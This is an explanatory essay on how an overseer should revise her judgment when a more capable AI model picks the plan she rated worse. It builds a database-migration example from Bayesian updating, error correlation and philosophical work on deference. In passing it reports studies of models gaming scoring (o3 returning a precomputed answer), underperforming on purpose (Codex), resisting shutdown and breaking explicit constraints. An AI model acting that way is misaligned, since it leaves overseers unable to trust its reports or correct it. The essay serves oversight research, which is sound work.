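# How an overseer should revise a judgment after a more capable AI model chooses the option the overseer rated worse

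## The disagreement and its possible explanations

People who deploy AI models often have an overseer approve or block the actions a model proposes. The overseer is a person, or a weaker model standing in for one. Sometimes a model more capable than the overseer chooses the option the overseer rated worse. That choice is some evidence that the overseer was wrong, but it may also be evidence that something is wrong with the model. The overseer has to weigh both possibilities before deciding whether to let the model go ahead.

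An engineer has to move a company's customer database to a new server. Plan A takes the service offline for a night and copies everything at once. Plan B keeps the service running and copies the data in stages, with the old and new databases side by side until the switch. After reading both plans, she is 70% confident that A is better. That 70% is her credence in A, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. She then asks a more capable model which plan to use, and it picks B without giving an argument, a confidence level or evidence. B was her dispreferred option, the one she rated lower before she saw the model's choice.

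The question matters because on many tasks overseers are no longer reliably better judges than the models they check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI model that had a search engine, asking both to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human raters 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of several raters raised human accuracy only to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human majority for those sentences and the AI for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. Always following the AI would therefore have been 1.6 points less accurate than this split, and never following it 8.7 points less accurate. The raters were crowdworkers with no particular skill at checking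 facts, and specialists might do better against a model in their own field.

One compromise is for overseers to give their own answer when they know it and follow the model otherwise. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suspect that this strategy produced some of the good results in an earlier oversight experiment, and they argue that it stops being meaningful oversight as models improve. It also doesn't help the engineer, who has an opinion but doesn't know the answer.

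### Four explanations

Why might a more capable model pick B?

1. The model knows something the engineer does not. A billing job writes to the old database at two every morning, and plan A would cut it off halfway.
2. It made a mistake. It misread the size of the largest table and concluded that the copy under plan A could not finish by morning, when two hours would do.
3. It understood the task differently. She asked for the "safest" migration and meant the one least likely to lose data. The model took her to mean the one with the least downtime.
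4. It has another aim. An automated test scores migrations by uptime, and the model picks whatever scores well, whether or not the customers' data arrive intact.

A model is aligned if it chooses by the overseer's aims and misaligned if it chooses by some other aim, but an aligned model can still choose badly. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which deals with AI agents that operate a computer, counts an unsuccessful action as aligned if it is a genuine attempt at the user's goal and meets conditions on authorization and side effects. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the system knew. An AI that overloads a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake, whereas one that knowingly goes against the developer's intent is misaligned. They use "know"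 very broadly, to include a bias the model picked up in training and never hides, so a misaligned model need not have a secret plan.

A model that misunderstood the task is harder to classify. It belongs with the aligned models because it would switch if someone told it what the engineer meant, but it judged the plans by a different criterion from hers. B may well be the plan with the least downtime, but she learns almost nothing from that about which plan is less likely to lose data.

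The model's advantage may also be something other than a single fact like the billing job. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a physician who wants only to monitor a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding, while an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner. The two may have different evidence, since the physician has seen and spoken to the patient. They may weigh the same evidence differently. Or they may differ in values, with the physician being cautious about the bleeding and the AI system about the clot. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standing rule to defer, to overrule or to call in a second physician, because each source of disagreement calls for a different response. They add that both parties may be partly right, so a short course of the drug might be the better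 treatment. The engineer may likewise end up with a plan that is neither A nor B.

Records of real work give some idea of how often the less flattering explanations apply. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer pushed back. They sorted these episodes into categories that can overlap. The largest, at 38%, was violations of an explicit constraint. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change, to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In 27% of episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. Faulty code figured in 18% of episodes and a wrong diagnosis of the project in 12%. These percentages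 don't show how often the agent knew better, because a developer who looked again and found that the agent had been right had no reason to push back. They also don't show why agents broke constraints, which may have been through inattention or some aim of their own.

### What further checking would find

If the model chose differently because it has information the overseer lacks, she should be able to find that information. Once the engineer looks through the scheduled jobs, finds the billing run and changes her mind, she no longer needs to trust the model about it. If the model is instead better at weighing facts she already has, there is no new fact for her to find, and she may have to wait for a trial run or the outcome to see whether the model was right.

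Suppose instead that she checks and B really is worse. That is strong evidence against the model having known better, but it does little to distinguish the other explanations, because a mistake, a misunderstanding and a different aim would each make a bad choice likely. *Model Incrimination*, a study of how to investigate suspicious behaviour in AI models, starts from this difficulty, that a concerning action can result from confusion and so does not establish misalignment on its own. She needs tests for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

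One test is to ask the model again. If its choice was a slip, it should sometimes pick A in twenty fresh attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of several reasoning models into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which does not. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of error that came from variance. The paper calls this share incoherence, and a critic objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the technical term gets confused with the ordinary word. The engineer needs only the technical sense. Varied picks are evidence against a settled aim. Consistent picks are much weaker evidence for one, since a model that misreads a badly labelled table will misread it every time. A better test for that kind of mistake is to tell the model the correct table size. If it made an honest mistake,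 it should now choose A.

If the model chose differently because it misunderstood the task, restating the task should change its choice. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a clear case, found while investigating reports that models resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when a message warned that its next request for a problem would shut the machine down. It made the request straight away in only 7% of runs. An advance instruction to allow the shutdown raised that to 84%, and a version stating that this instruction took precedence over everything else raised it to 100% of 1,000 runs. The researchers concluded that the model had been unsure which of two instructions took priority.

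The result depends on the wording, however. Palisade Research, the group that first reported the behaviour, tried its own clarifications and did not eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that resistance differed greatly between models and depended strongly on how clear the instruction was. A commenter on the Google DeepMind write-up objected that a model may have its own reasons to avoid shutdown and merely give explicit orders more weight, in which case the clarification overrides those reasons without removing them. The same objection applies to the migration. If the engineer spells out that she cares about data loss and the model switches to A, a misunderstanding is the most likely explanation, but a model that has another aim and still obeys clear orders would switch too.

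The disagreement comes from a different aim when the model can tell what the overseer wants and still chooses otherwise. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contains an early version of this test. Under its definition, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell which one the user wants. The code-writing model Codex met these conditions. Given examples with subtle bugs, it wrote worse code than it could, even when told to write correct code.

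METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports a later and starker case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program, but instead it found the answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned that. When asked afterwards whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, made almost no difference. Such instructions would have corrected a misunderstanding. But on some tasks o3 reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intentions, so that answer is weak evidence that a model did what the user wanted.

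The engineer can also change the situation while keeping the request the same. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson investigated several cases of odd behaviour in open models and found this by far the most effective way to check a suspected motive. In one experiment, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a surveillance company, and in 65% of runs it added a warning to investors. Removing the ethically troubling details from the company's files cut that to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. The engineer could remove the uptime score and ask again. If the model now picks A, the score led it to choose B. Even then she can't be certain of the motive, because an aligned model might have read the score as a statement of what she wanted. Aditya and Gerson warn more generally that it is often unclear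 what a change to the situation really changes.

### Three things to revise

The engineer has to reconsider her estimate of the two plans, her estimate of the model, and her decision to permit the action. Each can change without the others. If she finds the billing job, she thinks better of both B and the model. If she finds that the model misread a table, her view of the plans returns to about what it was, and she thinks the model is a little less careful. Evidence that the model has another aim might destroy her trust in it without changing her estimate of the plans. If she was sure enough of A, she can start to lose that trust as soon as the model disagrees.

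Whether the overseer should allow plan B depends on more than her estimate, or the model's, of which plan is better. She might come to think B is somewhat more likely to be better and still block it, because a failure halfway through B would permanently corrupt records, while plan A would at worst waste a night. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats handing a decision to an AI system as a choice in its own right, which depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how close its values are to one's own and what actions it has available. People let financial advisers invest for them, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' competence outweighs the difference in interests. By the same reasoning, it can be a mistake to hand a decision to an accurate model if it has the wrong values or can do too much damage.

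### Bayes' rule, calibration and independence

Bayes' rule states how a credence should change with evidence, and it is simplest in odds. A credence of 70% in A is odds of 7 to 3. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is better ÷ probability of the evidence if B is better)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a rehearsal of plan A fails, and such a failure is three times as likely when B is the better plan, the odds go from 7:3 to 7:9 and her credence in A falls to 44%. The model's pick changes the odds in the same way, by an amount that depends on how much more often the model would pick B when B is better than when A is. The same rule applies to the four explanations. If the model switches to A after she restates the task, this supports a misunderstanding only to the extent that the switch was less likely under the other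 explanations.

This assumes that the engineer's 70% is calibrated, meaning that about seven in ten of the plans she backs at that confidence prove better. Many people's confidence is not calibrated. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they overrated the precision of their own information. If the plans the engineer backs at 70% prove better only 55% of the time, she should start from odds of 55 to 45, and she will need much less evidence to conclude that the AI's plan is probably better. A model's confidence can also be calibrated or not, but a choice given without reasons includes no confidence level to calibrate.

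Two judges' errors are independent if one judge being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both judges are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% if the better judge errs only where the worse one does. Errors often overlap more than they would if they were independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and those of a model of similar accuracy, and 0.60 between the errors of two models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that people and language models tend to err together in forecasting, and that changing the models' prompts made the correlation negative in only one of twelve attempts.

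A weaker model in the engineer's place would therefore probably share more of the stronger model's blind spots than she does. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing an overseer from a different model family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Overlap also affects how much weight a second opinion deserves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats her own information and the AI's as separate when they partly coincide, and so counts the common part twice. The engineer would make the same mistake if she asked another model, heard B again, and counted it as a second independent vote.

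## What a choice alone reveals when the aims are shared

Suppose the engineer knows that the model is aligned and that it interpreted her request correctly. Then either B is the better option or the model made a mistake. She sees only that it chose B, without its reasons. How much should that change her judgment?

### The two-option rule

Let p be her credence in A, and let r be the model's accuracy, the probability that it picks whichever plan is better. The model can arrive at B by two routes. Either B is better and the model got it right, which has probability (1 − p)r, or A is better and the model got it wrong, which has probability p(1 − r). Her new credence in B is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

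credence in B = (1 − p)r / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

The engineer was 70% confident in A. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, a round number because measured accuracy varies a good deal between tasks. The probability that B is better and the model picks it is 0.27, and the probability that A is better and the model picks B by mistake is 0.07. Her credence in B therefore rises from 30% to 79%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The model is nine times as likely to pick B when B is better as when A is better, so odds of 7 to 3 for A become 7 to 27.

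If she had been 95% confident in A, the same choice from the same model would have raised her credence in B from 5% to 32%, but A would still be her favourite. B becomes the favourite only if r exceeds p. If they are equal, her credence in each option is 50%. Economists who study how people learn from one another's actions use the same arithmetic. In the simplest model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), everyone receives a private signal with the same chance of being right, so two opposite signals cancel out.

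The rule assumes that the model is equally accurate whichever plan is better. Suppose instead that it picks correctly in 98% of the migrations where a staged copy (B) is better, but in only 82% of those where an overnight copy (A) is better. It is still right 90% of the time if the two kinds of migration are equally common. But it picks B in 18% of the cases where A is better, so the engineer's credence in B rises only to 70%. If a model recommended B every time, it would be right whenever B was better, but she would learn nothing from its choice.

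A bare choice also doesn't show how strong the model's evidence was, since the model picks B whether its own evidence made B 51% or 99% likely. If the overseer could see those figures, and the model's evidence was separate from hers, her credence in B would be 31% in the first case and 98% in the second. The 79% is an average over cases she can't tell apart. Bikhchandani and colleagues trace this loss to the small number of available actions. A choice between A and B leaves out most of the information in the model's credence. If the model instead had to name a number between 0 and 1, and were penalized by the square of its distance from the truth, its best answer would be its exact credence.

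### How often the model is right in a disagreement

Suppose the engineer rates the plans correctly in 70 of a hundred migrations like this one and the model in 90, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 63 cases and both are wrong in 3. Only the model is right in 27, and only the engineer in 7. They therefore disagree in 34 cases, and the model is right in 27 of those, or 79%.

A model that is right 90% of the time is right in only 79% of its disagreements with the overseer. Most of its successes are easy cases that she also got right, so they produce no disagreement. This matches the two-option rule's result because her confidence on this occasion, 70%, equals her usual accuracy.

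The philosopher Adam Elga bases a general rule on this kind of probability in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). When an adviser disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand, supposing that the two of you would disagree in these circumstances. "Beforehand" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. Elga mostly discusses advisers who are as good as you are, but the rule also covers better and worse ones.

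In Elga's main argument, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you think you are equally good at it. Suppose that after every disagreement you could reasonably be 70% confident that you had called the race correctly. After enough races, you would conclude that you were the better judge without having seen any official results, which Elga calls absurd. The engineer would make the same mistake if she began by thinking that the model wins 79% of their disagreements but then sided with herself each time, gradually persuading herself that she was the better judge of migrations.

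A rival view, which Elga calls the right-reasons view, allows the engineer to keep her opinion if she assessed the evidence correctly, because she has good reasons for it and the model doesn't. Elga answers that even if she did, comparing verdicts gives her no evidence about which of them assessed the evidence correctly. Under his rule, she must still view her own judgment from outside, as one instrument among others. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) explores the difficulties with treating oneself this way, including whether anyone who does so could still trust her own convictions over someone else's without some prior reason to. The two-option rule does treat the engineer as an instrument, but it uses her confidence about this particular migration, which can differ from her average.

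That difference matters when the other answer looks absurd. Elga discusses an example in which you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner. You calculate that your share is $28, and your friend calculates that it is $280. Even if the two of you are normally equally good at arithmetic, you should think you are probably right, because you would have said in advance that answers that strike you as insane are usually wrong. An engineer who starts out 95% confident in A is in a similar position, and her credence in B reaches only 32% after the AI chooses B.

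Elga points out that the bill case depends on your knowing how absurd your friend's answer looks to you but not how absurd yours looks to your friend. An overseer who sees only the model's choice likewise knows how bad plan B looks to her but not how bad plan A looks to the model. If the model had added that plan A was out of the question, she would have less reason to rely on her own sense that plan B was out of the question.

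### Shared errors

The 79% figure depends on the engineer's errors being independent of the model's. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI judgments, independence is most plausible for easy cases, where people make scattered mistakes. It fails where both judges struggle with the same kind of case.

How much would that change the figure? Gorbett and colleagues give the chance that two judges are both wrong, in terms of their error rates e₁ and e₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

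chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

The engineer is wrong 30% of the time and the model 10%, so the chance that both are wrong can be anywhere from zero to 10%. It is 10% if she errs every time the model does. The table also includes a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the written answers of two models judging false claims.

| Both wrong in | They disagree in | Model right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
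|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (errors never overlap) | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| 3% (independent errors) | 34% | 79% | 95% |
| 6.4% (correlation of 0.25) | 27% | 87% | 91% |
| 10% (errors overlap fully) | 20% | 100% | 87.5% |

As the engineer's and the model's mistakes overlap more, their agreement becomes less informative and their disagreement more informative. With only two options, they always agree when both are wrong. At fixed accuracy, each additional shared mistake also removes one case in which the engineer alone is wrong and one in which the model alone is wrong. The model makes fewer mistakes, so the cases in which it alone is wrong run out first, and it is right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right in half of their disagreements, however much their mistakes overlapped.

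Shared blind spots are still bad for oversight. The model is wrong in 10% of cases in every row of the table, but the engineer notices fewer of those errors as the overlap grows. Gorbett and colleagues measure this as the fraction of the better judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing. The engineer exposes 70% of the model's errors if hers are independent of them, about 36% if the correlation is 0.25, and none if the overlap is full. An overseer who knows that she shares the model's weaknesses should move further toward it when they disagree, but be less reassured when they agree. In some pairings of models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, as many as 37% of the claims both models accepted were false.

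Adding a third plan can reverse the effect on disagreements. Suppose again that the engineer errs whenever the model does, but always picks a different wrong plan. They now disagree in 30% of cases, and the model is right in only two-thirds of those, lower than any figure in the table. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 AI judges disagreed with the human reference answer on 38 items in one test set, 8 in another and 4 in a third. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item. The paper notes that some items may be harder than others, which would cluster the errors even without a shared flaw in the judges. When an overseer has several options, it matters whether a hard case leads both judges to the same wrong answer or to different ones.

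### Shared evidence

The model may also have reached its choice partly from the same evidence as the engineer. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe each side's evidence as a collection of cues, some of which both may hold. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. If the person and the AI have no cues in common, she should simply add their log-odds. If they share some, she should first multiply each by a weight:

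weight on the person's evidence = (H − λM) / (H − λ²M)

weight on the AI's evidence = H(1 − λ) / (H − λ²M)

H is the amount of evidence the person holds, M is the amount the AI holds, and λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. When the AI has all of her cues and some she lacks, λ equals H/M. Her own credence then has a weight of zero and the AI's has a weight of one, so she should adopt the AI's credence. This comes close to what philosophers call total trust.

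The engineer can't use those weights because they require the AI's log-odds, and she sees only its choice. But she can apply the same assumptions about evidence to the choice alone. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and has all the evidence of an engineer who is right 70% of the time. When she is 70% confident in A and the model picks B, her credence in B should rise to 84%, compared with 79% if their evidence were separate. On the rare occasions when she is 95% confident in A, it should rise to 76%, rather than the 32% that separate evidence would justify.

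The difference is large because the model has already taken account of everything that made her favour A. If it still picks B, the rest of its evidence must favour B by more than hers favours A. The condition that r must exceed p doesn't apply here, because r was the model's average accuracy, and the model is much more accurate than that when it goes against strong evidence it has seen. An overseer who applies the simple rule counts her own evidence twice. Kong and colleagues show that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if she ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's.

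The engineer should therefore ask what relevant information she has that the model lacks. If she has been through two failed migrations at this company and never mentioned them, her confidence in A rests partly on separate evidence, and the simple rule is more accurate. She could also tell the model about those migrations and ask again. If it still picks B, that should change her judgment more than its first choice did, as long as the model can weigh what she told it.

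A choice can also provide no new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private signal and can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol should adopt even if her own signal is against it, because two signals outweigh one. Since she would adopt either way, her choice reveals nothing about her signal, and everyone after her is in the same position. This is called an information cascade. Similarly, if the model read in the project's files that two earlier reviewers had recommended B, it might have picked B whatever its own analysis showed. An engineer who has already taken those reviews into account should not revise the judgment again because of the model's choice.

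### When the size of the difference matters

The two-option rule assumes every mistake is equally likely, but a model is more likely to confuse two plans that are nearly equal than two that are far apart. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses a standard formula for this, in which the chance of picking the better option is Φ(gap/noise). The gap is the difference in value, the noise is the typical error in judging it, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a noise of 5 hours, a model would choose the better plan about 98% of the time if it saved 10 more hours of staff time than the other, and about 58% of the time if it saved only 1 more hour.

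Suppose the engineer now compares the plans in hours of staff time. Her estimate of the gap, A minus B, has mean m and standard deviation s. The model's measurement of the gap is the true gap plus noise with standard deviation t, and the model picks B if this measurement is below zero. From her point of view, the measurement has mean m and standard deviation v = √(s² + t²). Let z = m/v. The probability that the model picks B is then Φ(−z), and when it does, the measurement is on average m − v·φ(z)/Φ(−z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z.

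She should not adopt that figure as her own, because part of the surprise is probably noise. Only a fraction s²/v² of it reflects the real gap. Shrinking the shift by that fraction gives the graded rule:

mean gap after the model picks B = m − (s²/v) · φ(z)/Φ(−z)

Suppose the overseer expects A to save 10 hours more than B, with a standard deviation of 10 hours, and the model's estimate of that gap has noise with a standard deviation of 5 hours. She would give the model a 19% chance of picking B. When it does pick B, its estimate of the gap averages −6.1 hours, which is 16.1 hours below hers. On average, four-fifths of that difference is real and the rest is noise, so her estimate falls by 12.9 hours to about −2.9, which means she now expects B to save about three hours more than A.

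Suppose that she expects the same 10 hours but is surer of it, with a standard deviation of 5. The model's choice of B is more surprising, with a probability of 8%, but she should attribute half of the shift to noise. Her estimate falls by 6.6 hours, to about +3.4, so she still prefers A. The model's choice can now reverse her preference only if she expected A to save less than about 4 hours, compared with up to about 19 hours under the larger uncertainty.

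She also has to decide how much of the shift comes from B being better than she thought and how much from A being worse. If her uncertainties about the two plans are independent, the shift divides in proportion to their variances. She has run overnight copies for years but has never run a staged one, so perhaps four-fifths of the variance comes from plan B. Then about 10.3 of the 12.9 hours should improve her estimate of B, and the other 2.6 should worsen her estimate of A.

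The graded rule works only once in this form, because the engineer's uncertainty about the gap began as a symmetrical bell curve and the choice skews it. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normal distributions* (2018) proves that a normal prior combined with noisy two-way choices of this kind gives a skewed version of the normal distribution. If the engineer later saw a second choice between the same two plans, she couldn't just put her new mean and standard deviation back into the formula.

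### Agents whose mistakes the overseer cannot predict

The model could be so capable that the engineer would never catch it in a mistake. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. An agent is epistemically efficient if you can't predict which way its estimates are off. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always achieves at least as much, "under its own preferences", as the best strategy you can think of. Both kinds of efficiency hold only relative to a particular person or group and within a particular domain.

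An efficient agent can still be wrong. The entry compares it to the market for heavily traded shares, where prices can turn out badly mistaken, but hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction. Plan B might therefore go worse than plan A would have. But if the model is efficient relative to the engineer and shares her aims, she can't reasonably expect B to go worse once the model has picked it, however confident she was in A. Under the graded rule, her estimate of the gap could no longer stay above zero.

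Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates this with chess. A fairly strong amateur might beat a program from 1985, and could notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. An ordinary player can't find such habits in a program from 2015. If it makes a move you thought was poor, you should conclude that the move is better than you realised or that the one you preferred is worse. The time machine in the title is a more extreme case, a machine that looks into the future and always outputs whatever leads to the best result. This corresponds to setting the noise t to zero in the graded rule, which lowers the engineer's estimate to −5.3 hours in the first example and −1.9 in the second. Arbital adds that the time machine is more powerful than any real agent could be.

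Even in chess, a program's efficiency is relative to the person it is compared with. Arbital does not regard the programs of the time as efficient relative to all people, and allows that a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. An overseer with real expertise in one part of a problem may likewise be able to find a better option than the AI for that part.

The words "under its own preferences" matter just as much. Arbital's usual example is an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If its choice looks foolish, you should infer that the choice will produce more paperclips than you thought, which gives you no reason to want it. The engineer can infer that B is better for her only because this section assumes that the model's preferences match hers.

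In a discussion below the entry, a commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. An AI that is efficient relative to people is roughly one that is smarter than they are in every way, whereas the systems people usually discuss are smarter in only some ways. A respondent answers that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and that the idea is a useful answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will make an obvious mistake. But the respondent concedes that the conclusion often doesn't require assuming something as strong as efficiency.

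The objection is stronger for an overseer today. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. Another commenter on the Arbital entry guesses that when a Google Maps route seems stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is. The engineer needs a similar estimate for each kind of question. The model may be practically efficient relative to her at predicting how long a copy will take, but worse than she is at judging how much downtime her customers will accept.

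## When to adopt an expert's opinion in place of one's own

On questions where the model is a much better judge than the engineer, she could treat it as an expert and adopt its opinion, which is simpler than estimating error rates and how far the errors overlap. Philosophers have tried to work out what this policy commits you to. They call anything that deserves deference an "expert", whether it is a person, a weather forecast or an AI model. Most of their principles concern experts whose credences you can learn, but one also covers an expert that reveals only its choice.

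### Matching the expert's credence

The simplest idea is the Reflection principle: when you learn the expert's credence in a claim, make it your own. Elga treats his local weather forecaster this way. If her probability of rain is 60%, so is his. Let π stand for your credences and P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be. Then, for any claim q:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

If the expert's credences are some particular set ρ, your credence in q should be the one ρ contains.

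Reflection fails when the expert is modest, which in this literature means uncertain that its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. In an example from Dorst's *Evidence*, you and Imani sit on a panel, and one of you is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and you are 50% confident that she is. Suppose you learn that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. Under Reflection, you should remain 50% confident. But Imani is certain, so the expert must be you, and your confidence that Imani is the expert should fall to zero.

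The same thing happens with any modest expert. If you suppose that ρ is the expert's set of credences, you are certain of that under the supposition, but a modest expert isn't, so you can't match it on every claim. This is more than a minor puzzle because any fallible judge ought to have some doubt about its own judgment, and an overseer would hardly want a model that had none.

A popular repair, New Reflection, adds the missing information. You adopt the credence the expert would have if it also learned that it was the expert:

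π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

New Reflection gives the right answer about Imani, but it is too weak. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a case that carries over easily to the migration. Suppose the engineer is 50-50 between the plans and knows that the expert leans the wrong way. If A is better, the expert is 80% confident in B, and if B is better, it is 80% confident in A. The expert also knows this pattern and is unsure only whether it is the expert. If it were told that it is, it could work out from its own leaning which plan is better. New Reflection only requires the engineer to match what the expert would think after being told this, so she satisfies the principle. Yet if she let this expert choose, she would get the worse plan every time.

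### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions. To defer to an expert, on their account, is to prefer giving it power of attorney: whatever the decision, you expect to do at least as well if the expert chooses by its credences and your values as if you choose by your own credences. They then look for a rule about opinions that amounts to the same thing, and find it in total trust:

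E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

If you learn that the expert's estimate of the time plan B will save is at least five hours, your own estimate should be at least five hours too. Likewise, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at most five hours, yours should be at most five hours.

Total trust allows the expert to be modest because you don't have to adopt its exact probability. Suppose you are 50-50 between plans A and B, and the expert is 90% confident in A if A is better and 80% confident in B if B is better. Learning that it is 90% confident in A would make you certain of A, which violates Reflection. But the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you should be glad to let it choose.

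Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust and the preference for the expert's decisions are equivalent, at least where the number of possibilities is finite. For a choice between two plans, there is a short proof that total trust implies the preference. Let X be the value of B minus the value of A, and set t to zero. The expert picks B when its estimate of X is at least zero. If you totally trust it, your own estimate is then also at least zero. When it picks A, your estimate is at most zero. Whichever plan it picks, you expect that plan to be at least as good as the other, so you can't expect to gain by settling on one in advance.

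With more options, the argument is indirect. Suppose you totally trusted the expert but still expected to do better by fixing some option in advance than by following the expert. Then the expert must agree in at least one of its possible states of opinion. Take the state in which it expects the largest gain from fixing its current favourite, and call that favourite O. In any state where the expert expects so large a gain from fixing O, O must be its favourite, because it would expect an even larger gain from fixing a different favourite. But whenever O is its favourite, following the expert means taking O, so fixing O gains nothing. The expert therefore expects a gain in states where you should expect none, which contradicts your total trust in it.

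Conversely, suppose total trust fails. For example, on learning that the expert estimates X will save at least 10 hours, you would expect it to save only 8. If the expert has to choose between X and a fixed saving of just under 10 hours, it takes X exactly when its estimate is at least 10. In those cases you expect X to save only 8 hours, so you would do better to take the fixed saving every time. You would therefore rather make this decision yourself than leave it to the expert.

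The two-plan case applies directly to the engineer, provided that she and the model value the outcomes alike. If she totally trusts the model and sees it pick B, she has to expect B to be at least as good as A, however strongly she favoured A and even if the model gives no argument or confidence level. If she can't accept that conclusion, she didn't totally trust the model on this question. When she was 95% confident in A on evidence the model lacked, its choice of B raised her credence in B to only 32%. Keeping A was reasonable in that case because she would have had no reason to hand over the decision in the first place.

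By another of their theorems, you totally trust an expert only if your own opinion is a weighted average of the opinions you think the expert might have. Suppose an engineer expects the model's credence in A to be either 90% or 10%. If her own credence is 95%, it falls outside that range, so she doesn't totally trust the model. If it is 70%, she passes this check, but that doesn't guarantee total trust. The expert who always leans the wrong way also passes, because 50% lies between 20% and 80%.

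Trusting the expert about every yes-or-no claim is also not enough. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find an example in which a person does so but would still be wrong to let the expert decide for her. She gives three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A gamble pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. She expects a loss of 0.26, but the expert will expect a gain and accept the gamble whatever its credences turn out to be. The engineer should likewise distinguish the claim that B is probably better from the claim that B is better on average. A model may pick B for its higher average value even when it estimates that A will probably be slightly better.

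Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if you expect to score best by giving your real estimate. Expecting the expert to do better on only one such measure isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, a person expects the expert to have a lower squared error than hers on every claim, yet when the expert is 90% confident of a certain claim, she should be only 80% confident. A model with a better average score than the overseer's may therefore still not warrant total trust.

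### An overconfident adviser who should still decide

The discussion so far has assumed that the expert is an expert on everything. Dorst and colleagues observe that most real deference is local, as when you trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. They define local total trust by applying the same rule only to quantities that depend on the question at hand. They conjecture, but have not proved, that local total trust is also equivalent to preferring the expert's decisions on that question.

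Local trust can be right even when the adviser is overconfident. Take four equally likely cases, adapted from one of their examples. In two of them, the adviser is certain which option is better and is right, once about A and once about B. In the other two, the adviser is 60% confident in B, but B is better in only one. So when the engineer hears "60%", her confidence in B should be 50%.

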